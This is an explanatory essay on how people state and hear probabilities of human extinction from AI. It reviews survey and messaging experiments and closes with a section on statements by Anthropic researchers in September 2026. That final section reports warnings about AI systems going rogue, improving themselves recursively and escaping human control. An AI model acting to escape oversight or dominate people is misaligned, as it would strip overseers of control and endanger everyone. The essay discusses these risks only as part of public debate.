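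The figure should also be no more exact than the thinking behind it. Anna's arithmetic gives 8.75%, but three guesses can't support two decimal places, so "about 9%" is more honest. Budescu and colleagues' general rule is to match the precision of the message to that of the evidence.

### When "50%" means "I don't know"

Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) concluded in *Fifty-fifty=50%?* that some people say "fifty-fifty" to mean that they have no idea. In several earlier surveys, people who were asked to estimate the probability of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, had given suspiciously many answers of exactly 50%. This excess vanished when the researchers replaced the open question with a scale of explicit options.

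*Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* reports a similar result from a survey in Britain. People greatly overestimated the chance that an infected person would die, and often put it above 50% for somebody at higher risk. Participants' comments suggested that, to some of them, an "average" risk felt like 50% or the middle of the slider.

Having no idea how likely something is is not a good reason for saying 50%. By that reasoning, a person who knew nothing about AI, nuclear war or engineered viruses would give each a 50% chance of causing human extinction this century. If the dangers were independent, the person would have to conclude that humanity had only a 12.5% chance of surviving all three.

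Some p(doom) figures may include answers from people who picked the middle of the scale because they didn't know. Before the talks at the Harvard event, the median answer fell in the 40% to 60% band. Fixed bands should have helped, but anyone who didn't know could still pick the middle one. Pollsters could borrow a follow-up question from *Measuring risk perceptions* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2012). Bruine de Bruin and Carman asked 1,020 people to judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and also to say whether each answer was a good estimate or they didn't know the chances.

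When Emad Mostaque calls extinction a coin toss, or Geoffrey Irving puts it at about one half, listeners can't tell whether the speaker has weighed the evidence and found it evenly balanced or doesn't know. A speaker who has found it evenly balanced could add that evidence for 20% or 80% would surprise him. Otherwise, it would be clearer to say "I don't know, but I can't rule it out."

### Ranges, hedges and trust

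Experts often worry that people will stop trusting them if they admit to being unsure. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). In the first, participants read a short text about unemployment in Britain, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One group saw only the estimate, another also saw a minimum and a maximum, and a third read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

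On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with a range and 3.51 with a sentence saying the number was uncertain. The first two averages are too close to show a real difference. The sentence clearly lowered trust, even though it didn't tell readers how large the uncertainty was.

Van der Bles and colleagues pooled their first four experiments and measured effects as *d*, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

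| | Range beside the estimate | Sentence saying the estimate is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 (no clear effect) | −0.21 |

The fifth experiment took place on the live BBC News website in October 2019. Readers of an article on unemployment saw the rate as 3.9%, as "an estimated 3.9%", or as an estimated 3.9% with a range from 3.7% to 4.1%. The range made the figure seem less certain but didn't reduce trust in the number or in the statisticians. The word "estimated" alone had no clear effect on any of these. In an earlier experiment, readers also didn't notice any uncertainty when that word was the only sign of it. So someone who says "my estimate is 10%" probably hasn't conveyed that she is guessing.

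A larger follow-up mostly confirmed these results. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care for COVID-19. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of seven, and adding the general sentence about uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. Only the general sentence reduced trust in the source, by just 0.12 points.

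These were all facts about the present, and people may be more forgiving when an expert can't predict the future. Kerr and colleagues therefore ran a second study with 2,309 people in Britain, some of whom read a forecast of about 591 deaths a day in the coming week. Adding a range of 371 to 1,081 made no measurable difference to trust. The general sentence again lowered trust in the number (*d* = 0.25) but not in the source.

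The evidence is mixed. An earlier study of COVID-19 forecasts, which Kerr and colleagues cite, found that people trusted scientists less when they saw a range of future deaths instead of one figure. People can also react in opposite ways even when the average effect is small. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, describes research on environmental risks in which 25% to 49% of participants thought a range made an agency look honest and competent, while 8% to 20% thought it made the agency look dishonest or incompetent.

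There are also good reasons to doubt that the results apply fully to p(doom). The experiments used official statistics and short-term forecasts. Their widest range was a fall in unemployment of between 17,000 and 215,000 people, so even there the maximum was less than thirteen times the minimum. Anna's range runs from under 1% to more than 50%, so its maximum is more than fifty times its minimum. Readers hardly reacted when van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of a range, but that is a much smaller change. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a 2025 review, suggests that people may prefer narrow ranges to wide ones.

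Besides, the experimenters put their ranges around quantities that somebody had measured or modelled, whereas p(doom) is a belief, and listeners may not see why someone would give a range for her own belief. Anna can explain it by giving the assumptions behind each end: "If I take the most hopeful view of each step I get less than 1%, and if I take the gloomiest I get more than half."

Lower trust in a number isn't always a failure, because people should rely on a figure less once they learn it is a guess. Hinton's remark that anybody who gives such a number is making a wild guess may well reduce confidence in his 10%, and he would presumably be content with that. The research gives speakers a reason to replace "it's very uncertain" with a range where they can, but not to hide how they reached the figure.

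### Converting between periods

To compare estimates for different periods, a reader can turn each into a yearly risk. Suppose that the chance of extinction is 10% over ten years and the same every year. Humanity then has a 90% chance of surviving all ten years, so the chance of surviving one year, multiplied by itself ten times, must come to 0.9. The general formula is:

yearly risk = 1 − (1 − total risk)^(1 / number of years)

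For 10% in ten years, this gives 1 − 0.9^(1/10) = 0.0105, or about 1.05% a year. Dividing 10% by ten gives 1%, which is close enough for conversation, but this shortcut gets less accurate as the total rises. For 50% in ten years, it gives 5% a year instead of the correct 6.7%.

Suppose somebody else puts the risk at 10% to 20% within thirty years, or between 0.35% and 0.74% a year. Her top figure is twice the first speaker's, but it implies a lower yearly risk. A newspaper that printed both estimates without their time periods would make her look like the more worried of the two.

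Yearly figures are useful for comparisons with other yearly figures, such as the limits safety regulators set for dangerous industries, but they are less suitable for headlines. "About 1% a year" sounds mild, but if that risk continued for eighty years, roughly a human lifetime, the chance of extinction would be 57%.

The calculation also assumes that the risk is constant, which fits AI poorly. Most people who give a high p(doom) are thinking mainly of systems that don't exist yet. If nobody builds superintelligence for five years, nearly all of a 10% ten-year risk falls in the second five, at about 2.1% a year. The risk might then drop sharply once people learned to control such systems or agreed not to build them. Governments could also change the risk at any time.

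Even if the true danger never changed, a sensible forecaster's yearly estimate would fall as time passed without a catastrophe. Suppose she gives a 20% chance to a pessimistic theory of AI, under which humanity has a 50% chance of dying out in any ten years, and an 80% chance to a theory under which there is no danger. Her ten-year risk is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. If humanity survives those ten years, she should lower her confidence in the pessimistic theory to about 11%, because survival was less likely under that theory than under the other. Her risk for the next ten years is then about 5.6%, down from 10%. Her initial estimate for the whole twenty years would be 15%, whereas applying the constant-rate formula to her 10% ten-year risk gives 19%.

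A converted figure is useful for checking whether two people roughly agree, but a reporter shouldn't attribute it to either of them. For example, a reporter shouldn't quote someone who said 10% by 2036 as saying 1.05% for next year.

### Aeroplanes and Russian roulette

Many people explain a 10% p(doom) by asking who would board an aeroplane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) has a variant in which Boeing's head of safety tells passengers that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that the company doesn't know how to make it safe. Others prefer Russian roulette, in which a player loads one chamber of a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at his own head.

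| | 10% risk of extinction from AI within ten years | Aeroplane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing | Russian roulette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of death | 10% over ten years | 10% in a few hours | 16.7% in a moment |
| Basis for the odds | Personal judgement | Tests and crash records | Counting the chambers |
| Who can decline | Almost nobody | Every passenger | The player |
| Who dies | Everyone or no one | The people on that flight | The player |
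| Benefit to the person at risk | Disputed, possibly very large | The journey | None |

Comparing AI to an aeroplane with a 10% chance of crashing conveys the size of the risk accurately. People who hear 10% as "probably fine" can see what it means if they imagine an airport with 500 departures and 50 crashes a day. Passengers also have to trust experts whose work they can't check, as the public does with AI.

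A passenger who hears the odds of a plane crash can get off, but people can't opt out of the risk from AI. Speakers who compare the two therefore often add that all of humanity is on board and the doors are locked. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also brings in the objection to imposing a risk on people without their consent. Much of the horror then comes from the locked doors, which would be nearly as objectionable if the chance of a crash were 1%. Someone who only wants to explain the size of the risk should leave out this detail.

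The odds also rest on different evidence. An engineer who says that one flight in ten will crash has presumably found a fault or seen other aircraft of the type go down, whereas a researcher who puts the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% may be unsure whether there is a fault at all. Axios notes that inside an AI company the figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. This is a fair criticism of the comparison, but it doesn't help the developers much, because no regulator would let an airline sell tickets for an aircraft its engineers understood so poorly.

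The last difference is that there are many flights, but extinction could happen only once. If a tenth of all flights crash, nine-tenths of passengers still arrive and investigators can learn from the wreckage, whereas nobody would be left to investigate an extinction. The Boeing variant fits better here because it concerns a whole generation of aircraft that the company hasn't finished developing.

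Russian roulette conveys that a single unlucky outcome can't be undone, and its odds of one in six lie between Hinton's 10% and 20%. But for someone whose figure is 10%, it overstates the risk by two-thirds, and a revolver with ten chambers would be accurate. Listeners may also imagine the player pulling the trigger repeatedly. If he spun the cylinder and fired once a year, he would have an 84% chance of dying within ten years.

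In Russian roulette, the player normally chooses to play. When people say that companies are playing Russian roulette with humanity, they mean that somebody else is holding the gun, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell bases his moral argument against the developers on this point. That version correctly conveys the lack of consent. Its main weakness is that a roulette player gains nothing useful and cannot improve his odds, whereas developers claim that AI could cure diseases and that their safety research lowers the risk. They may be wrong about both, but a speaker who uses this comparison assumes they are without arguing for it.

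A ten-sided die is enough if the speaker only wants to convey how likely a catastrophe is: "I think it's about as likely as rolling a one." The die still has known odds, but the comparison doesn't involve death, consent or profit. It is also less dramatic than a crash, which may be an advantage, because frightened people can stop paying attention to how probable the danger is.

### Published advice on risk comparisons

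The best-known advice on this subject comes from *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons*, a 1988 manual by Vincent Covello, Peter Sandman and Paul Slovic for chemical plant managers who had to talk to their neighbours about dangerous substances. They ranked types of comparison by how acceptable they expected the public to find them. The highest-ranked types compared the same risk at two different times, a risk with an official standard, or different estimates of the same risk. Comparisons between doing something and not doing it ranked somewhat lower, and comparisons with unrelated risks, such as smoking or driving, ranked last. A neighbour who is told that the plant is safer than driving may object that he chose the risk of driving but not the risk from the plant.

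The comparisons with the aeroplane and Russian roulette both belong at the bottom of this ranking. Citing the rise in the AI Impacts median from 5% to 10% between two rounds of the survey would compare the same risk at two different times. Setting the researchers' 10% beside the superforecasters' 0.38% would almost compare different estimates of one risk, though the two figures cover different periods and events. Anna's pair of figures, with and without a slowdown, compares acting with not acting.

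The ranking rested on the three specialists' judgement. For *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?* (1990), Emilie Roth and colleagues asked four groups of people how acceptable they found each of the manual's 14 example statements. The answers did not correlate with the ranking. This doesn't prove the advice wrong, because people judging a statement on paper may react differently from people who live beside the plant. But it does mean the manual can't be cited as evidence that the public will resent a comparison with flying.

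The manual was also meant for managers who wanted to calm people down, and it warned that a comparison with driving would look like a trick to make neighbours accept the plant. A speaker who compares AI with a doomed aeroplane usually wants to alarm people. Her listeners might still suspect a trick, especially if she works for a company that would profit from making its product seem powerful. A comparison with last year's estimate is less likely to raise that suspicion, and anybody can check it.

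## What experiments show about messages on extinction from AI

A warning about extinction from AI can change a listener's beliefs, priorities or actions. She may come to think extinction is more likely, rank it higher among the problems she wants governments to work on, or take action, such as signing a petition or writing to her representative. Campaigners usually want action, but researchers mostly measure belief because they can do so with one survey question. A message can change one of these without changing the others, so a claim that it "worked" means little unless we know which one changed.

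### Belief

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiments on the subject. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, in May, had 3,000 split evenly between the United States and Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 in the United States. All participants except a control group read five headlines, each with a short opening text. For one group, all five presented AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Other groups read about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. Hoes and Gilardi kept the style constant by having ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

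People who read the extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe than the control group did, by an average of 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. The average would rise by 0.25 if one reader in four moved up a point and the others didn't change their ratings.

This rise isn't quite a change in p(doom), because nobody gave a percentage and the question asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" the harm. A reader may decide that AI could kill everyone without thinking this more likely to happen. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the ambiguity after February, so they later asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The control group read nothing, so part of the rise may come from reading any five worrying items about AI. In February, the extinction headlines also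 raised ratings of AI's capacity for present harms by 0.18 points.

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that* describes an informal poll for AI Impacts, run in four rounds with about 570 members of the American public, 500 of them in the main round. Each person estimated, as a percentage, the probability that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven short texts and answered again. Ten texts gave the arguments collected in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. The eleventh, a control, argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

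In the main round, 65% of people gave the same estimate before and after reading, 20% gave a higher one and 15% a lower one. The ten real arguments raised the average estimate by about 1.3 percentage points, which is very little compared with the average of 24%. In an earlier, much smaller round, where counterarguments were printed under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them.

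With about 45 people per text, the poll can't rank the arguments reliably. But it suggests that researchers shouldn't rely on asking people how compelling they find a message. Participants rated the text about music the third most compelling of the eleven, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates. One person rated an argument four out of five and cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

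Noah C. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, got a much stronger result in a pilot experiment. His participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, and 79% then reported that they had become more concerned. But it's easy to say yes when asked whether a warning you've just seen affected you. The AI Impacts poll compared people's answers before and after, and only a fifth of them moved up. The difference between concern and probability may explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

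At a public event at Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for another 35, and then took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the survey answers that 89 attendees gave before and after. Their median estimate of the risk moved up one band, to between 60% and 80%, and the mean rose by about six percentage points. People who had known less about the subject changed their estimates more.

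| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing about the subject before. The experts' fall comes from just two people, so it could easily be chance.

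Kestin and Soares had no control group, such as people who answered twice without hearing the talk in between. Some people would have picked a different band the second time anyway, but that can't easily explain why 29 moved up and only 6 moved down. Social pressure might, because everybody in the room knew what Soares hoped they would conclude, and anonymous answers only partly solve that problem. The audience was also self-selected, and only about half of the roughly 180 people who came are in the matched sample. Kestin and Soares were also assessing their own event, since they were its moderator and speaker.

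The pattern by familiarity is also hard to interpret because Kestin and Soares asked people only after the event how much they had known beforehand. People whose views had just changed might have decided in hindsight that they had known very little, which would produce some of the pattern in the table even if familiarity made no difference.

### Concern about present harms

Critics of talk about extinction argue that it distracts from harms AI already causes, and that this suits AI companies. Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments mainly to test this "distraction hypothesis". If it were true, people who had read the extinction headlines should have rated present harms as less serious than the control group did.

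In May, participants who saw messages about extinction from AI rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. After they corrected for this, the May result narrowly missed the threshold (p = 0.051). In the larger June experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, indistinguishable from zero. A 95% interval calculated from its p-value runs from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the one in May looks unlikely. Ratings of how *likely* present harms were did not fall in either experiment.

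This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people care less about biased algorithms. It's weaker evidence against the worry many critics have, which is about newspaper space, legislators' time and research money. Those are scarce, so more for one danger can mean less for another, whereas a participant could rate both dangers nine out of ten. Being asked about present harms also reminded participants of them, and readers of a newspaper that had dropped the subject would get no such reminder. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not *automatically* come at the expense of present ones.

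Participants in all groups thought present harms were much more likely than an existential catastrophe. More surprisingly, they rated the impact of the two about equally. This may be partly because the scale stops at ten, however bad the outcome. But other research suggests that people don't see extinction as uniquely bad.

### How bad people think extinction would be

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked his readers to compare three outcomes. In a version adapted by Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, the outcomes are no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Nearly everyone ranks them in that order, from best to worst. The question is whether the step from nobody to 80% is worse than the step from 80% to 100%. Someone who counts only deaths will pick the first step, which kills four times as many people.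 The second step is worse if all the generations that would never live also count, since humanity could recover from losing 80% of its members. Schubert and colleagues describe people who choose the second step as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

The researchers put the question to 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 Oxford students, with different versions for randomly assigned groups. The table shows how many of those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order found extinction uniquely bad.

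| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| People die, with no further prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% | Not tested |
| People become unable to have children, but nobody dies | 47% | 29% | Not tested |
| People die, with a prompt to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | Not tested |
| People die, and survivors' descendants would have a very long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

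Without a prompt, most people seem to think of the victims. More people thought about the end of the species when the victims were zebras, or when humans were sterilised and nobody died, though the American result for sterilisation is not statistically clear. A few sentences about the long term had a similar effect, and a description of a future without war, crime or depression had the largest effect.

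The people who talk most about extinction tend to see it differently from other people. When Schubert and colleagues surveyed people devoted to reducing existential risks, most of them found extinction uniquely bad. A safety researcher who says "extinction" may be thinking of the million years of future that humanity would lose, while her listeners are thinking of eight billion deaths. If so, "AI could kill everyone" will alarm them only a little more than "AI could kill most people".

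She could also describe the future humanity would lose, but this might not help her, because the developers promise a wonderful future too. A listener who has just heard about a world without disease or poverty may decide that companies should build it faster. Schubert and colleagues couldn't test that, since their scenarios didn't involve AI. They also measured how bad people found extinction, which doesn't show how much people would give up to prevent it.

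### From belief to priority

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) ask why people who think extinction is bad, fairly likely and preventable don't consider it the top priority. Their five studies concern extinction from any cause, and AI is one of several examples.

Of 185 Americans asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general", 63% agreed. But when another 251 Americans ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. People can easily agree that something is a top priority when they aren't asked to consider what they would have to postpone.

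The Harvard survey has this weakness because it used the Center for AI Safety's sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", which people could agree with without ranking it against other problems. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%, so belief and priority rose together, but only on that kind of question. Among the wider public, 26% of Americans disagreed with the sentence, most often because they thought other problems matter more, according to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*.

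Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should be the top priority. The median answer was 30% among Americans and 40% in a Chinese sample. The same people's median estimates of the actual risk were far lower, at 5% and 15% respectively.

Suppose a speaker persuades an American with typical answers to raise his estimate of the risk from 5% to 20%. By any measure of belief, the message would be a great success. But he would still put hospitals and schools first, because his estimate would have to reach 30% before he gave AI risk priority over them. Hinton's estimate of 10% and Musk's of 20% are also below that threshold.

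If people prioritise preventing extinction only when its probability passes a threshold, lowering that threshold should make them rank it higher. Coleman and colleagues tested this with 1,000 Americans. Half of them first said how likely a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million people would have to be to become the top priority. This was meant to help them see how much worse it would be to lose the whole world. Their median threshold for human extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% in the control group. All participants then chose between spending on extinction risks and spending on five present-day issues, on a scale from −3 (strongly favour the present issue) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction). The two groups' averages were 0.64 and 0.54, too close to show a real difference.

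In another experiment, with 568 Americans, half spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to calculate expected value, which means multiplying the probability of an outcome by how good or bad it would be. The lesson included cases in which an unlikely disaster deserves attention because it would be so harmful. The training lowered people's median estimate of the risk from 12% to 5%, but the two groups gave the risk almost the same priority. On the same scale, the trained group averaged −0.69 and the control group −0.68.

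This is the best available evidence that people's estimates of the risk can change separately from the priority they give it. But the estimates fell, and a message that raised them might affect priority differently. The measure of priority was also unstable. The two experiments drew their control groups from the same online panel two months apart, yet one group leaned towards preventing extinction and the other towards present issues, a difference of more than a point. Something in the way the questions were asked apparently affected the answers more than either lesson did.

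People may have a fairly fixed view that healthcare comes before preventing extinction, rather than deriving their priorities from probabilities, and invent a threshold when a researcher asks for one. Coleman and colleagues favour something like this explanation but can't rule out others. Some people may think relieving suffering now is more important than protecting people who don't exist yet. Others may believe that extinction is preventable in principle but that nobody knows which measures would help.

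### From priority to action

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to find out which messages would make people sign a petition or contact their local representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk did worst.

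Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that jobs and children have the most potential to "mobilize" people. However, respondents in the test only chose between sentences on a screen, and nobody signed a petition or contacted anyone. In the AI Impacts poll, how compelling people found a text was a poor guide to its effect on them. Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups give another reason for doubt, because participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

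The method also shows only how the messages compare with one another. Even if all 18 made people more willing to act, one theme would still rank last. To find out whether a message about extinction has any effect, the researchers would have needed a group that saw no message. Each theme also had only three messages, and the mental health theme did badly largely because of an odd one, in which somebody said AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Three different messages about extinction might have scored better or worse.

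The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete*, a short summary of the paper, describes extinction as the weakest theme "across all demographics". In the full results, however, extinction was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, and came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The authors work for the Centre for Future Generations, the Seismic Foundation and the agency Blue State. They worry about extinction from AI and want the public to demand regulation, so they have no obvious motive to make the theme look weak, but they have an interest in the strategy the result supports. They recommend campaigning on jobs and children first, then using the public pressure to win rules, such as safety tests before release, that would also reduce catastrophic risks. Much of the polling behind this strategy is Seismic's own. They admit the strategy could fail if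 politicians respond with something narrow, such as age limits for chatbots.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons why warnings of extinction don't mobilise people. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. All three are plausible, but the researchers concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of them applies to AI. They also discuss *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, which in their view influenced opinion and policy even though it dealt with mass death. They attribute this to viewers' familiarity with pictures of Hiroshima and, for many, memories of the Second World War. If that's right, warnings of extinction from AI may fail because people can't picture it, and a more concrete account might help.

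Another possible obstacle is that people don't think they can do much about the risk. Coleman and colleagues asked 251 Americans how far various actors could reduce the risk of extinction if they wanted to, on a scale from 1 to 7. Governments averaged 5.8, companies 4.9 and typical citizens 3.0. Someone with this view may think extinction is likely and important but still do nothing, because they see it as a job for governments. A probability alone gives them no reason to change their mind. The warning would also need efficacy information, which tells people what actions would reduce the threat and whether they can take them. None of these studies compared warnings with and without efficacy information.

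Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to support or sign a petition for responsible AI development. That would be closer to a test of action than anything in the message test, but they don't report the result in their article, which concentrates on capability, likelihood and impact.

### The missing experiment

Most people come across p(doom) as an estimate from a named person whose job is given, such as 10% from a Nobel laureate or 25% from the head of an AI company. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the probability in such a warning, the kind of person who gives it (a developer, an academic or an official), or whether that person goes on building AI. This is the most important gap in the research, because the dispute about developers is largely about the fact that they give these warnings and keep building AI.

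The closest evidence on how people react to the number itself comes by accident from the AI Impacts poll. Of the ten arguments it tested, the one from expert opinion did worst at raising people's estimates. A commenter pointed out that its text put the experts' p(doom) at around 5%. Participants' estimates averaged 24%, so many of them had just learned that experts were less worried than they were. This explanation is plausible, but each argument had so few readers that the result could be noise, and some readers may simply distrust experts. If this explanation is correct, a stated 10% will alarm a listener who had thought the risk was 1% and reassure one who had thought it was 30%.

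Evidence on how the speaker affects people's response to a warning is just as indirect. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* reports that Americans view AI scientists less favourably than scientists in general, and worry most about unintended consequences of their work. People may therefore respond differently to a warning from an AI researcher than to one from, say, a climate scientist, but a survey of attitudes can't show how. They might trust the researcher less, or more because she is speaking against her own field.

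*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reports, from a 2023 American survey, that people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing it down or banning some kinds. Trust in government and trust in the AI industry were also related to support for such policies, but in opposite directions. A company head who gives a high p(doom) may change both how risky AI seems and how far people trust her industry. These are correlations, so they can't show which change would matter more, or whether listeners would trust her more for her candour or less because she keeps developing AI.

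An experiment could separate these effects by giving everyone the same sentence, such as "I think there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years", and changing only the description of the speaker. One group would read that she runs an AI company and intends to keep building, another that she has just resigned from one, and a third that she is a professor who has never worked for one. The researchers would measure belief, priority, action and anger separately. If all three groups believed the figure equally but the group that read about the executive was angrier, the extra anger would have to come from her accepting the risk and imposing it on others, since the estimate was the same.

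## The Anthropic researchers' statements of September 2026 and the public response

In September 2026, statements by two Anthropic researchers came close to being an unplanned version of the missing experiment. Jacob Coxon left the company and said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger agreed, estimated the probability and kept his job. Nobody controlled who read which post, so the episode can't show how much each difference between the two men mattered. But their exact words are on record, as are the reactions of journalists and the public.

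### The posts

Coxon, a 27-year-old from Britain, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. On Tuesday 8 September he announced his resignation on X. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reprints most of what he wrote. He said that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He gave no probability, but wrote that the people who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He denied that this was a marketing stunt and claimed that senior people sound calmer in the press than in private.

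Coxon also asked why people who believe this keep building AI. He said that many people at OpenAI hadn't taken in what was at stake, while those at Anthropic had but thought nobody else would act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves, despite the risk". He called this a "hubristic gamble" that should not start in a private company's Slack channels. He was optimistic that developers could coordinate, but thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

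Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He replied within minutes, according to Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?*. "Jacob is correct here", he wrote, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to solve it. He added that the risk from present models is low, as Anthropic says in its latest Risk Report. He was worried instead about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little human help.

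Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems that are hard for people to check, posted the same day in a personal capacity. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes him as saying that extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" could come in the next few years, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. He thinks developers continue because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing less responsible rivals. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Exec Admits ‘We Do Not Yet Have A Plan’*, he also said that present methods can only "nudge AIs towards better behavior", and that the industry's tentative plan is to build an AI that aligns its successors better than people can align today's systems. Marks gave no numerical estimate of the risk. He said he stays because he hopes his safety research will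 make extinction less likely.

By the end of the week Coxon's post had over 110 million views, according to Axios. A view means only that the post appeared on a screen, so fewer people must have read it. Coxon also gave interviews. In one on American public radio, transcribed in WYSO's *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue* (2026), he said that if there was "even a tiny chance" of such a system going rogue, it would be able to dominate humanity. His objection evidently didn't depend on Hubinger's 10%. He compared the developers to people in *The Lord of the Rings* who see someone else carrying the ring of power and decide that they had better take it themselves.

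Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, wrote in support. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Such a loss of control is a different event from the one Hubinger described, although Christiano said that most people could die if it happened.

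Neither company immediately commented to CNBC, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?*. In June, Anthropic had warned that people might be more likely to lose control of AI systems that could fully improve themselves. That warning gave no probability or date, and it drew far less attention than Hubinger's did three months later. Within days of the posts, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in favour of slowing AI development. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) presents the essay as a response to the employees' warnings, which is possible, though pressure for a slowdown had been building all summer.

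### An estimate taken as acceptance

Hubinger's reply was more specific than most published estimates. He named an event (AI kills all humans) and a period (the next decade), and he made clear that the estimate was his own ("I personally think"). He did not explain how he reached the figure or what he assumed governments would do. "More than 10%" also has no upper limit, so someone who thought the risk was 60% could truthfully have written it.

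Hubinger did not name a level of risk that he would accept for himself or anyone else, and he did not say that Anthropic should carry on. The words about gambling were Coxon's, and it isn't clear that Hubinger agreed with them. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekanın "tüm insanları öldürebilme" ihtimali yüzde 10'dan fazla*, a Turkish report, notes that Hubinger was quoting one particular post, about what the people building AI believe. His comment "Jacob is correct here" therefore endorsed a claim about their beliefs. He seems to have disagreed with Coxon at least in part about whether Anthropic was acting responsibly, since he said the company was trying its best.

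Much of the coverage obscured this distinction. Axios wrote that Hubinger "publicly backed Coxon", and Hindustan Times that he "backed his stance", though it specified further down which part he had agreed with. A reader who saw only the summary could easily conclude that an Anthropic researcher had accused his employer of gambling with people's lives and continued to work there.

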